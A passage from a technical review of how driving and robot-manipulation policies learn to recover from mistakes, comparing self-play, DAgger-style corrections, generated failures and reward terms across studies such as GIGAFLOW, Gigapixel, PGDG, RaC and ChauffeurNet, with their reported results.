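Here τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the new policy give to action a, and λ is a weight of 0.075. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two give every action the same probability. Suppose that near a narrow gap the anchor gives 60% to slowing down, 30% to holding its speed and 10% to speeding up, while the policy gives 10%, 20% and 70%. The sum is then about 1.0, so the penalty is about 0.075. Training averages this penalty over the situations that the policy reaches in self-play, including ones that no human driver in the recordings met.

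The test put each policy into 10,000 new scenes under log replay.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived with no collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. It also made the remaining collisions milder, with the share involving a speed change of more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. For comparison, a SMART traffic model fine-tuned with CAT-K on the full Waymo data (52 days of driving) had an at-fault rate of 1.6%.

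But departures from the road more than doubled with the 30-minute anchor, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. One possible reason is that the penalty pulls the new policy towards the anchor even in situations that the recordings don't cover.

The main change was in pace. Drives lasted 3.8 seconds on average with self-play alone and 6.4 seconds after anchoring. The unanchored policy drove through narrow gaps where the anchored one waited for others to pass. The discount factor helps explain the difference. At 0.99 per step and ten steps per second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds, so the faster drive receives about 30% more discounted reward.

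The policy can't have learned error recovery from the 30-minute anchor, which completed only 37% of the test scenes by itself. The policy became competent through self-play, and the human data influenced which of many workable driving styles it learned.

The 30-minute figure doesn't include everything the method takes from human driving, because every training scene also takes its road layout, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo recordings. The anchored policy's at-fault rate was 0.7% with 50,000 training scenes and 14% with only 10. So varied starting situations matter a great deal, even when the policy generates its own experience from them.

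The advantage over imitation shrinks in hard scenes. In the 200 scenes where the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths, the policies anchored on 30 minutes to 30 hours of driving had at-fault rates between 2.1% and 2.8%, compared with 2.7% for the fine-tuned SMART model and 4.9% for self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that hardly any physically possible response would have avoided them.

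*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger source of human habits, a traffic model fine-tuned with CAT-K. This reference model takes the whole scene as input and assigns a probability to each of 200 short moves, while the self-play policy's input covers only its surroundings. Training rewards the policy for moves to which the reference model assigns a high probability, and penalises differences between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's.

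On the Waymo realism test, self-play alone scored 0.710 and this method scored 0.741. The reference model scored 0.766, but it is about 50 times larger than this method's policy, which collided and left the road less often. HR-PPO, an older method that uses a behaviour-cloned anchor with the same limited view as the policy, scored only 0.716.

The policy does more than copy its reference model. When Chang and colleagues used a tiny reference model that scored 0.636, the policy reached 0.732. The penalty for differing from the reference mattered most. In a version for pedestrians and cyclists, removing this penalty lowered realism from 0.729 to 0.607, while removing the reward for reaching a destination made almost no difference.

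Rewarding likely moves, by contrast, barely improved realism and made behaviour less varied. That makes sense because people in the same situation act differently, so a policy that always picks the most common action is less like them as a group.

In the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training, so the policy may also have learned something about people from those paths. The realism score is also an imperfect measure of good driving. In one scene, the simulated car drove straight on, legally and safely, but scored lower because the recorded car had turned into a car park.

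### From exact positions to camera images

A real car has to work out from its sensors what GIGAFLOW's agents are simply told. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws each agent's view as a camera would see it, but with plain boxes for vehicles and strips for lane markings. Their training has three stages:

1. A teacher policy learns by self-play from exact positions, using a version of GIGAFLOW's method.
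2. A student policy then drives every vehicle in the simulator from the drawn images. At each situation it reaches, the program copies the scene and lets the teacher drive on from there. The teacher's path becomes the student's training target.
3. The image-processing part of the student learns to treat real photographs like drawings of the same scene. The part that plans the path stays fixed.

The second stage is DAgger, with a program as the expert. The student therefore learns by imitation, but the corrections it imitates come from a reward, and no stage uses a human path as a target. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score.

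Rowe and colleagues compared the resulting policies with policies that had the same network design but learned by behaviour cloning from human driving. One version of the network predicts a single path, and the other chooses among 64. They tested the policies on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed real streets, and on NAVSIM-v2, which scores plans first from the car's original position and then from positions shifted away from it.

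| Policy | HUGSIM | NAVSIM, original positions | NAVSIM, shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, behaviour cloning | 20.7 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| Single path, Gigapixel | 33.2 | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| 64 paths, behaviour cloning | 35.7 | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| 64 paths, Gigapixel | 38.5 | 77.8 | 63.5 |

The Gigapixel policies did worse than the cloned ones when they started from the original positions, but better from the shifted ones. The coverage explanation predicts an advantage only from the shifted positions, whereas a policy that was simply better at driving should have improved from both. The overall NAVSIM score, which combines the two parts, rose from 25.5 to 29.5 for the single-path version and from 48.3 to 50.1 for the other version.

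Training on human driving combined with the altered-path data of Tian and colleagues gave a still higher score, 54.7, though the selection of that data favoured paths that score well on this kind of test. On HUGSIM the same combination gave 38.1, about level with Gigapixel.

Rowe and colleagues also started a car near the edge of the road, where it had to turn slowly and carefully to stay on. The Gigapixel policy slowed down and steered back to its lane, while the cloned policy steered too little and left the road. This tests a correction directly, which the GIGAFLOW work does not do, but it is a single example chosen for illustration.

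The cloned policy with 64 paths scored 32.5 in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, compared with 21.6 for the Gigapixel policy. The cloned policy tended to drive fast, which let it outrun cars trying to hit it, while the Gigapixel policy gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole test, the cloned policy collided at an average speed of 5.3 m/s and the Gigapixel policy at 2.0 m/s.

The teacher can see road users that are hidden from the student, which is the same problem as in the earlier example of the cyclist behind a van. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dropping the teacher. It uses a faster renderer and a smaller network to train a policy by reinforcement learning directly on rendered camera views, for about 35 million km. The policy drove nearly as well as a version that received exact positions. It has not yet been adapted to real photographs.

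### Do the other cars have to be copies?

In self-play, a policy learns from the results of its own actions in traffic made up of its copies. The evidence is stronger for the benefit of learning from its own actions than for the benefit of that traffic. In Rowe and colleagues' HUGSIM comparison, a policy trained by behaviour cloning in the Gigapixel simulator scored 18.6. DAgger with one student car among recorded traffic raised the score to 30.1, and letting the student drive every car raised it to 33.2. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the student's own situations. The last 3.1 points may also be partly due to more training data, because every car in the scene then provides some.

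*DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent benefit from self-play. It compared a teacher that was the only learning car, among recorded and rule-driven traffic, with one that shared the road with up to ten copies of itself. The two did about equally well on six closed-loop tests, although the self-play teacher had trained for twice as many updates.

The best traffic for training may depend on the traffic the policy will later face. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against recorded road users. When tested among such recordings, these policies had an at-fault collision rate of only 0.2–0.3%, lower than any of the team's self-play policies. The rate was 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Recorded drivers never react, so a policy can learn to rely on exactly how they move.

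Newer systems mix different kinds of traffic. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, note that GIGAFLOW's worlds contain no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians. They add these to real road maps, along with cars that follow fixed rules, and use no human demonstrations. Their policy ranked first on both the nuPlan test and InterPlan, a benchmark of rarer and more interactive situations. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards and ways of moving, whereas all of GIGAFLOW's agents move like vehicles of different sizes.

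## Do robot manipulation studies show the same effect?

Robot manipulation, which means moving objects with robot arms and grippers, is a harder test of the coverage explanation than driving because a mistake can move the object the robot needs to handle. A car that has drifted half a metre can steer back into its lane, but a robot arm that misses a bowl may push it across the table or tip it over, so returning to the recorded path no longer brings the arm to the bowl. Training on recoveries usually raises success in manipulation too. However, most studies count only completed tasks, and few give the baseline the same amount of data, so it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from learned corrections.

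Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, sort failures into four levels by what the robot has to do next:

- The grasp failed but nothing moved, so the robot can simply try again.
- The object moved a little, so the robot has to change its grasp.
- The object tipped over or landed somewhere unusable, so the robot has to put it right before continuing.
- Something else now blocks the task, so the robot has to clear it away.

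A second attempt or a changed grasp is still a version of what the demonstrations show, but righting a bowl or clearing an obstacle is an extra step that a clean demonstration never contains. Some failures can't be corrected, as when a glass has fallen off the table or a car brakes too late to avoid a crash.

### Where the mistakes and the corrections come from

*RESample* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy make mistakes and keeps runs in which the policy recovers by itself. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called PGDG to disturb a single demonstration in a physics simulator. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Dream2Fix, which changes the actions in a successful recording and uses a world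 model to generate the resulting failure. For comparison, *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses recoveries that people demonstrated on purpose.

| Study | What takes the robot off course | Where the correction comes from | Same amount of data as the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | The policy's own actions | The rest of the same run, if it returns to familiar behaviour | In one comparison |
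| Dai and colleagues | A program varies one demonstration | Simulated runs that still succeed, plus a search at risky moments | Not stated for the main baseline |
| Li and colleagues | A program alters recorded actions | Reversing the known alteration | No |
| Hu and colleagues | The policy | A person | Only for data that people recorded |

Of these four, only Xue and colleagues take both the mistakes and the corrections from the policy's own runs. *FAR* (2026) has a similar aim and fine-tunes a policy on the robot's own retries after failures, in nine simulated tasks and three real ones.

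### How a failed grasp becomes a training example

Li and colleagues take a recording of a successful task, such as a robot arm putting a lid on a pot, and turn it into a failure with a known correction.

1. A program finds the moment when the gripper closes on the lid.
2. It changes the recorded actions around that moment. It can close the gripper late, close it too weakly, leave it open or shift the arm sideways. In this example it shifts the arm two steps in the +x direction and three in the −y direction.
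3. A world model called Ctrl-World generates a video of what the changed actions would have led to, in which the gripper misses the lid.
4. Automatic checks filter the videos. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, judges whether the attempt really fails and whether the picture has serious errors. Other programs check that the visible movement matches the commanded one, that the joints stay within safe limits and that points in the scene move smoothly.
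5. A program writes the label by reversing the known change: move two steps in −x and three in +y before grasping.
6. The video and the label together form one training example.

The checks kept 58.1% of the generated failures, more than 120,000 examples. Li and colleagues used them to train a separate vision-language model, not the robot's policy. Given a video of an attempt, this model outputs a suggested fix, which another program converts into arm movements. The robot then replays the corrected attempt.

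The label describes how the failed attempt should have gone, which is not always the right thing to do next. If the gripper had knocked the lid 3 cm to one side, the corrected movement would also miss. The method suits failures that leave the object roughly where it was.

Li and colleagues report a correction accuracy of 81.3% for their trained model, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without this training. The test used synthetic failures from the same process as the training data. The measure also gives partial credit, so when the gripper is misplaced, a model that correctly identifies the type and stage of failure but moves the arm the wrong way along both axes still scores 50%.

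On 100 recordings from a real Franka arm doing ten tasks, accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 37.4% for the best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash. When the robot carried out the suggested fixes, it recovered from 46% of the failures in these recordings, compared with 36% using Gemini's suggestions. For failures of the robot policy OpenVLA, the recovery rates were 40% and 30%, respectively.

These last results come from real robots and measure recovery directly, which is rare in this field. But each rate comes from 50 runs and the gaps are at most five runs, so they could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also don't report how often a plain second attempt would have worked.

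### Learning from the policy's own failures

Small errors matter most when a robot grasps, aligns or places something, so Xue and colleagues look for mistakes at those moments. When the arm is moving slowly and the gripper is active, their system samples several continuations from the policy. A learned score estimates how well the demonstrations support each action and whether the action leads towards the kind of success they show.

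The method selects a continuation whose scores start low and end high. For example, the gripper might close to one side of a cube, open again, move over and close around the cube. Like RoaD's choice among candidate driving paths, this works only if the policy sometimes recovers by itself.

Xue and colleagues tested three policies on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The average success rate rose from 77.0% to 89.0% for Diffusion Policy, from 93.1% to 94.8% for VLA-Adapter and from 90.9% to 92.9% for π0. All three policies gained more on the long tasks (19.0, 3.2 and 7.6 percentage points, respectively), as expected under the coverage explanation if errors build up over time. However, the policies also trained for longer after receiving the new data, which could explain part of the improvement.

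A comparison on one group of LIBERO tasks, with Diffusion Policy, gave every method the same amount of added data.

| Added data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5% |
| Runs with random actions inserted | 73.0% |
| Ordinary runs of the policy | 74.8% |
| Selected runs that stray and return | 76.5% |

Ordinary runs account for 6.3 of the 8 points gained, and selecting runs with recoveries adds only 1.7. Random actions did nearly as well as the policy's own runs, which fits the earlier finding that injected noise can provide much of the benefit. The selected data had a much larger effect in the main results, where the same policy reached 89.0% on this group of tasks. Xue and colleagues do not explain the difference.

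On a real Galaxea A1 arm, average success over four tasks with blocks and cups rose from 40.0% to 56.3%. The largest gain was in stacking two cups, from 20% to 45%. Xue and colleagues don't give the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are. All their success rates count completed tasks, including runs in which nothing went wrong, so they don't measure correction separately. In one run they show, the improved policy straightens a misplaced cube, but they don't report how often it does so.

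### Recoveries built from a single demonstration

A mistake in timing can be as serious as a mistake in position. Dai and colleagues had a two-armed robot turn a large cardboard box about each of three axes and, in a fourth task, pass a bar. One of the turns flips the box in less than half a second. If a hand touches the box a few millimetres from the intended point, it may push too early, too late or in the wrong direction, and the controller has no time to correct the error.

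Their baseline follows MimicGen, a method that shifts a recorded movement to match a new object position. The hands then move correctly relative to the box's starting position, but small tracking errors can still upset the timing of contact. PGDG starts from these shifted movements and adds several steps:

1. A program varies the movement and runs each version from start to finish in a physics simulator.
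2. It discards every run that fails the task.
3. Among the successes, it favours runs that stray noticeably from the demonstration without going beyond what is usually recoverable.
4. It removes near-duplicates and uses the remaining runs to choose the next variations.
5. After five rounds, it picks a few of the riskiest moments and searches for better actions there. The new actions have to lead to success when the rest of the original movement follows.

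This method produces thousands of runs from one human demonstration. The expert doesn't need to demonstrate recoveries. The method doesn't require running the policy either, so the mistakes may not be ones the policy would make. Attempted corrections are tested in simulation to see which ones work.

In 40 simulated trials per task, policies trained on this data did better than the baseline on all four tasks:

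| Task | Shifted demonstration | PGDG |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the box (roll) | 45% | 78% |
| Flip the box (pitch) | 38% | 93% |
| Turn the box (yaw) | 70% | 97% |
| Pass the bar | 68% | 90% |

In 40 trials per task on the real robot, PGDG also did better on every task, and success at flipping the box rose from 35% to 82%. Most of the remaining failures involved slipping. Real cardboard bends and its edges round off under pressure, whereas the simulated box was rigid. Fine-tuning GR00T, a large pretrained robot model, on PGDG data instead of the shifted demonstrations raised average success over the four tasks from 46% to 77%.

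These gains are large, but the two kinds of data differ in more than their recoveries. PGDG's runs also have contact timing that works in the simulator, which might improve a policy even if it never makes a mistake. Dai and colleagues found that generating more runs without removing duplicates did not reliably help, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test in *DiscoDemo*, training the same pretrained policy separately on 3,000 successful demonstrations from each of several sources. They tested each resulting policy on four single-arm tasks, with 150 simulated trials and 20 real ones per task. The policy trained on shifted demonstrations succeeded in an average of 39% of trials in simulation and 24% on the real robot, compared with 29% and 25% for a version of PGDG.

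This version included only the disturbance stage, because PGDG had no official code, and none of the tasks was as fast as flipping the box. Even so, the result suggests that when the number of demonstrations is fixed, each extra recovery takes the place of an example of something else, a drawback that larger datasets can hide. The PGDG data contained several variations of the same starting scene, so its 3,000 demonstrations covered fewer different scenes.

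Park and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that generates data, with an added reward for finding different ways to complete the task. Policies trained on this data succeeded in 62% of simulated trials and 78% of real ones. Without the added reward, the success rates were 40% and 39%. More varied successful demonstrations therefore helped a great deal, even though the method never deliberately introduced mistakes.

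Park and colleagues also tested PLD, which comes closer to self-generated data. PLD uses reinforcement learning to adjust an existing policy's commands, and successful runs of the combined policy become the training data. Its success rates averaged only 23% in simulation and 14% on the real robot, although Park and colleagues had changed the method so that they could train it with their resources.

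Corrections still helped even when the successful demonstrations were varied. Adding DAgger labels, or data collected by disturbing the expert as in DART, further raised the success of policies trained on either version of the generator's data.

### When people demonstrate recoveries on purpose

Recoveries are rare in ordinary robot recordings. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of recordings of human-operated robots, and found a recovery in 3.68% of the episodes. Their method, RaC, is designed to collect more recoveries. They tested it on three real tasks with two xArm-7 arms: hanging up a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a takeaway box. They ran each policy 60 times on each real task and 100 times on a simulated assembly task.

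The policy starts each attempt, and a person takes over when a failure seems close. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar position, which Hu and colleagues call "recovery", and then completes the current step, which they call "correction". Both movements are part of getting the task going again. For example, if a hanger misses the collar of a shirt, the person pulls it out and inserts it again. The episode ends there, and the policy trains on what the person did.

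In HG-DAgger, the person chooses how to intervene, and most interventions continue the task from the awkward position. Backing out first undoes progress, but it is often easier to learn than inserting the hanger from a bad angle, and it gives the policy another chance. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot always backs out successfully, three attempts give a success rate of 94%. If it backs out successfully only half the time, the rate is 74%.

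RaC reached a 78.3% success rate on shirt hanging with five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, but it used different robots and a different network. Hu and colleagues found in their own laboratory that RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as recording full demonstrations. It also did better than HG-DAgger with the same amount of human-recorded data.

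That comparison does not control for the total amount of data. When the policy completed a task without help, the whole run went into the training set but did not count towards the budget. The full-demonstration baseline had no such extra data. In the simulated task, part of the gain over HG-DAgger also came from ending the episode immediately after each intervention.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is the most informative about corrective data in general. In both methods, a person responds to the policy's own mistakes, so the policy gets new situations and competent actions. The methods differ most in the kind of action. RaC's data had one to two frames of pushing forward for every frame of backing out, while ordinary interventions had three to ten. A simulator that generates corrections may need to include backing out as well, and a reward for every bit of progress could discourage it.

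Hu and colleagues also found that the success rate rose roughly in line with the number of recoveries the policy made during successful runs. This suggests that the policies had learned to retry, which a success rate alone can't show. But the policies that recovered more often came from later rounds of training and had learned from more data of every kind, so the trend doesn't show that recoveries caused all of the improvement.

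Some sources of human corrections are more useful than others. *EgoRecovery* (2026) compares recoveries recorded on the robot with cheaper recordings of people performing recoveries, at a fixed total collection cost. Replacing some of the robot recordings with human ones improved recovery, but replacing too many made it worse. Training on 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones worked less well than training on 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones.

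### Tests that start after the failure

A test of recovery has to start from the error, as with the drifting car. In *Recova* (2026), an AI agent develops recovery skills in simulated copies of real tasks. The paper includes examples in which the robot fails with recovery switched off and succeeds from the same starting state with it on. These are selected examples, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it works.

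*ORPA* (Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) created failures by moving objects and calculated corrections from the original successful demonstrations. Its system learns to adjust a policy's actions when a person gives a hint such as "too left". In simulated failures, success at passing a cube between two arms rose from 60.0% to 92.3%. On a real two-armed robot, the average score on each of three tasks rose by only 0.03 out of 1, equivalent to about one more completed task in 30 trials. The real tests of the original policy included no induced failures, so they can't show whether recovery improved as much as in simulation.

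Liu and colleagues built a larger test of 2,178 simulated scenarios from failures that six robot models had made on LIBERO tasks. Each scenario begins after something has gone wrong. The model OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of the ordinary tasks but only 20.8% of these scenarios. They are hard by design, because Liu and colleagues kept only failures that a robot could not recover from by carrying on as before. Success still varied clearly with the type of failure. In the largest group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 39.4% of scenarios that needed only another try, but none of the six models succeeded when it first had to clear an obstacle.

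To see whether training on recoveries helps, Liu and colleagues added 3,184 recorded recoveries to the ordinary training data of two models. Four people recorded them from 413 other failure scenarios.

| Model | Recovery before | Recovery after | Ordinary success before | Ordinary success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20.8% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

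The test on ordinary tasks could hardly have detected a benefit from what the models learned about recovery, though Liu and colleagues conclude that this learning hardly carries over. If every failed run passes through a state like those in the recovery test, about 16% of GR00T's ordinary runs must reach one, because it recovers from 17.8% of such states and fails in 13.5% of ordinary runs. Recovering from another 3.4% of these states would raise ordinary success by about 0.6 points, and the measured rise was 0.7. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is only 0.2 points, too small to measure reliably with ten trials per task.

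Recovery also depends on more than corrective examples. It got worse as the number of actions the models carried out between observations rose from 4 to 32, although longer action sequences can help a robot avoid compounding errors. Giving OpenVLA-OFT an image of the scene from the start of the task raised its recovery rate from 20.8% to 26.8%, slightly more than the human recoveries did. The image shows where things were before the failure, which the model can't always work out from the current scene. The same change raised GR00T's recovery rate by only 1.1 points, while the human recoveries raised it by 3.4.

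## Is it the new situations that help, or the reward and other changes?

Training a policy on its own simulated drives usually changes more than the situations it encounters. It may also add a penalty for crashing, extra training steps, practice with the simulator's images, or a teacher that reacts only to things the policy can observe. The policy may also stop relying on a misleading cue, such as its own previous action. Any of these changes could reduce crashes without teaching the policy to correct its mistakes, so a lower crash rate alone is weak evidence that the new situations caused the improvement.

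### Separating practice from reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, came closest to separating the new situations from the reward. They worked with the driverless-taxi company Waymo and used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They compared four methods:

- **Behaviour cloning** never drives during training.
- **MGAIL**, a version of GAIL, learns from its own simulated drives to resemble the recordings, without a safety reward.
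- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) drives in the simulator and learns by trial and error from a safety reward, without demonstrations.
- **BC-SAC** adds imitation of the demonstrations to SAC.

BC-SAC looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the average return over the policy's own simulated drives. The second is an average over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely to choose the human's action. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. In situations far from the recorded driving, only the reward guides the policy.

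The reward rₜ is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the road edge. The car loses half a point per step when it is half a metre from another vehicle, and one point per step when it touches one. The penalty for approaching the road edge grows in the same way and reaches two points a metre beyond the edge.

The policies in the table were trained on the hardest tenth of segments, as ranked by a classifier that rated how likely a Waymo planning program was to crash or nearly crash in each one. Lu and colleagues found that this training set worked best for every method. The table gives the share of test segments with a collision or road departure. Progress is the distance the policy covered compared with the human driver.

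| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General test set | Progress (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The general test set comes from a different collection of recordings, so its failure rates can be higher than those for the hardest 50%.

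Unlike behaviour cloning, MGAIL lets the policy practise in situations its own actions lead to, but it has no safety reward. In the hardest 1% of segments, its failure rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than behaviour cloning's. BC-SAC adds the reward and lowered the rate by another 1.6 points, so practice and reward contributed about equally there. In the general test set, all of the improvement came from practice, and BC-SAC did slightly worse than MGAIL. SAC used both practice and reward but no demonstrations, and it drove slowly and failed more often than behaviour cloning in three of the four columns.

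These comparisons are imperfect. The cloned policy chose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC could output any value. MGAIL's measure of resemblance to human driving is also a kind of reward, though it has no specific penalty for crashes. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and for behaviour cloning and MGAIL the hardest-segment figures varied by almost a point between runs. BC-SAC may also be safer partly because it drives more slowly, since a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something. But adding a small reward for progress made it cover much more ground with little loss of safety.

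The choice of recordings mattered more than practice and reward combined. A cloned policy trained on the full mix of 6.4 million segments failed in 9.74% of the hardest test segments. Training on about 400,000 hard segments instead reduced this to 5.79%. Adding both practice and reward after that produced a smaller improvement.

Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of MGAIL and 40 of BC-SAC by type. MGAIL's included 16 side scrapes and 8 road departures, while BC-SAC's included 8 side scrapes and 2 road departures. An explicit penalty should make such failures a smaller share of the total. Passing a parked van with 5 cm to spare and scraping along it are almost the same path, so a measure of resemblance to human driving barely distinguishes them.

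In 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures, and 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle hit the policy's car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The test used log replay, so the other vehicle could not brake as a real driver might have. Some of these failures may therefore be harmless deviations, and the results can't show how any of the policies would cope with drivers who react.

### A reward without any new drives

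None of the four methods applies a reward to the recordings alone. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, did this with conservative Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning. Offline methods learn from a reward but use only a fixed set of recordings. This one works as follows:

1. A formula gives every recorded moment a reward for following the route, with penalties for closing in on the vehicle ahead and for uncomfortable movements.
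2. A critic network learns to estimate the total reward that follows each action.
3. Training lowers the critic's estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings, because those estimates are mostly guesses.
4. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

This policy succeeded in 54.4% of 1,000 new scenes and collided in 4.1%. A cloned policy with the same network design, trained on the same recordings, succeeded in 17.3% and collided in 31.1%. Neither policy drove during training, so new training situations can't explain the difference.

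However, the cloned policy was a weak baseline. The behaviour-cloned policy in the GIGAFLOW comparison collided in only 4.6% of scenes from the same simulator, though the details of the two tests differ. The reward may have fixed problems that better cloning would also have fixed. The result still shows that a large gain over an imitation baseline does not have to come from new situations.

### Penalties need something to penalise

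Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, added off-course examples and penalties one at a time. Their network received a drawn top-down view of the road and learned from about 60 days of expert driving. To create an off-course example, a program took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original one. The program invented these errors rather than taking them from the network's own driving, but they still test the coverage explanation.

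The penalties grow as the car's predicted position overlaps more with other road users or the area outside the road. One test had 20 variations in which the car started off-centre on a curve, pointing the wrong way. In another, the car approached a parked car 20 times.

| Version | Returns to its lane | Hits the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never | About half the time |
| With off-course examples | From slower starts (half the cases) | About half the time |
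| With penalties as well | From slower starts (half the cases) | About half the time |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | Always | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | Always | 10% of the time |

The second row directly supports the coverage explanation. The test measured whether the car steered back after being placed off-centre, and the only change in training was adding off-course examples. But these examples alone did not visibly reduce collisions with the parked car.

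The penalties, in turn, depend on the off-course examples. Expert recordings contain no collisions, so once the network predicts paths close to the recorded ones, the collision penalty is almost always zero and has almost no effect on training. In some off-course examples, the car hits another vehicle or drives over a kerb, so the penalties apply. But the network is also trained to imitate the bad path in those examples, which works against the penalties. Lowering the weight of imitation helped because it reduced this conflict.

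The final improvement therefore can't be split neatly into a share for new situations and a share for penalties. Bansal and colleagues did not test the penalties without the off-course examples, but by this reasoning the penalties alone would have had little effect.

### More training and familiar images

Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a driving policy on expert recordings of 272 hard nuPlan scenes, which raised its score only from 60.67 to 60.79. One round of fine-tuning on the policy's own mistakes in the same scenes raised the score to 71.64, and five rounds raised it to 83.52. The policy had therefore already learned most of what it could from the expert's driving in these scenes.

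The improvement could still have more than one explanation. The method's training targets mostly follow the expert near the recorded path, but further away they come from rules about good driving, so the policy got a new objective along with the new situations. The first round also made the policy much more cautious. Its collision score rose from 75.6 to 91.4 while its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. By the fifth round, progress was back at 91.8 and the collision score was 93.2, so caution can't explain most of the final gain. The test used the same scenes as the fine-tuning, so all of these scores are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar roads.

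Familiarity with simulated images can matter a lot. *OPTED* compares several kinds of fine-tuning, each with the same number of passes through the training scenes, for two camera-based policies, TransFuser and VaVAM. The table gives their AlpaSim scores out of 100.

| Fine-tuning | TransFuser | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Human drives re-rendered in the simulator | 12.8 | 25.2 |
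| Own drives, with the recorded path as the target | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Own drives, with targets from the teacher | 41.8 | 37.1 |

As in the RoaD experiments, the re-rendered human drives isolate the effect of the images. For VaVAM, they produced 21.3 of the 33.2 points gained, or 64%, compared with 29% of RoaD's gain. For TransFuser, they halved the score, so familiarity with the images can't explain its improvement. The effect depends on the policy, so every experiment with rendered images needs its own such control.

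Changing the controller, which turns VaVAM's planned path into steering and braking, helped more than training on VaVAM's own drives. VaVAM does not receive its current speed as an input, and on fast roads it often plans a path that is too slow for the car. The standard controller responds by swerving. Limiting the combined braking and cornering forces raised the fine-tuned policy's score by 13.5 points, from 37.1 to 50.6, without further training. Training on VaVAM's own drives with the teacher's targets had given it 11.9 points more than training on re-rendered human drives. Some failures that look like poor recovery may therefore begin with a plan the car cannot physically follow.

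### An expert who sees what the learner sees

*LEAD* shows how much a policy can gain from demonstrations that are easier to imitate. One of its experiments kept the network and the amount of data fixed and changed only the planning program that produced the demonstrations. The new planner ignores pedestrians and traffic lights outside the camera's view. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and it leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across their path, because the policy can't judge their speed precisely.

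Policies trained on the new planner's demonstrations scored 34.1 on the long routes of Longest6 v2, compared with 22.5 for policies trained on the old planner's, even though the new planner did not drive better than the old one. Changing how the network receives its route raised the score further, to 42.1. Both improvements came without the policy driving during training.

The new demonstrations added only 1.4 points on Bench2Drive, where routes are much shorter. A larger gain on long routes than on short ones is weak evidence that a policy has learned to correct its mistakes, because the same pattern appears without any corrective data. Zhong and colleagues reported this pattern for RoG-DAgger, but their method also matches the expert's field of view to the policy's. Their results don't show how much of the gain came from that match and how much from the corrections.

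The LEAD policy still has trouble returning to its route after a large deviation. The paper attributes this to training data that stays on the route, apart from small shifts in the camera view, and suggests DAgger or reinforcement learning as a remedy. So a better match between expert and learner can greatly improve normal driving and still leave the policy weak in situations its training data doesn't cover, as the coverage explanation describes.

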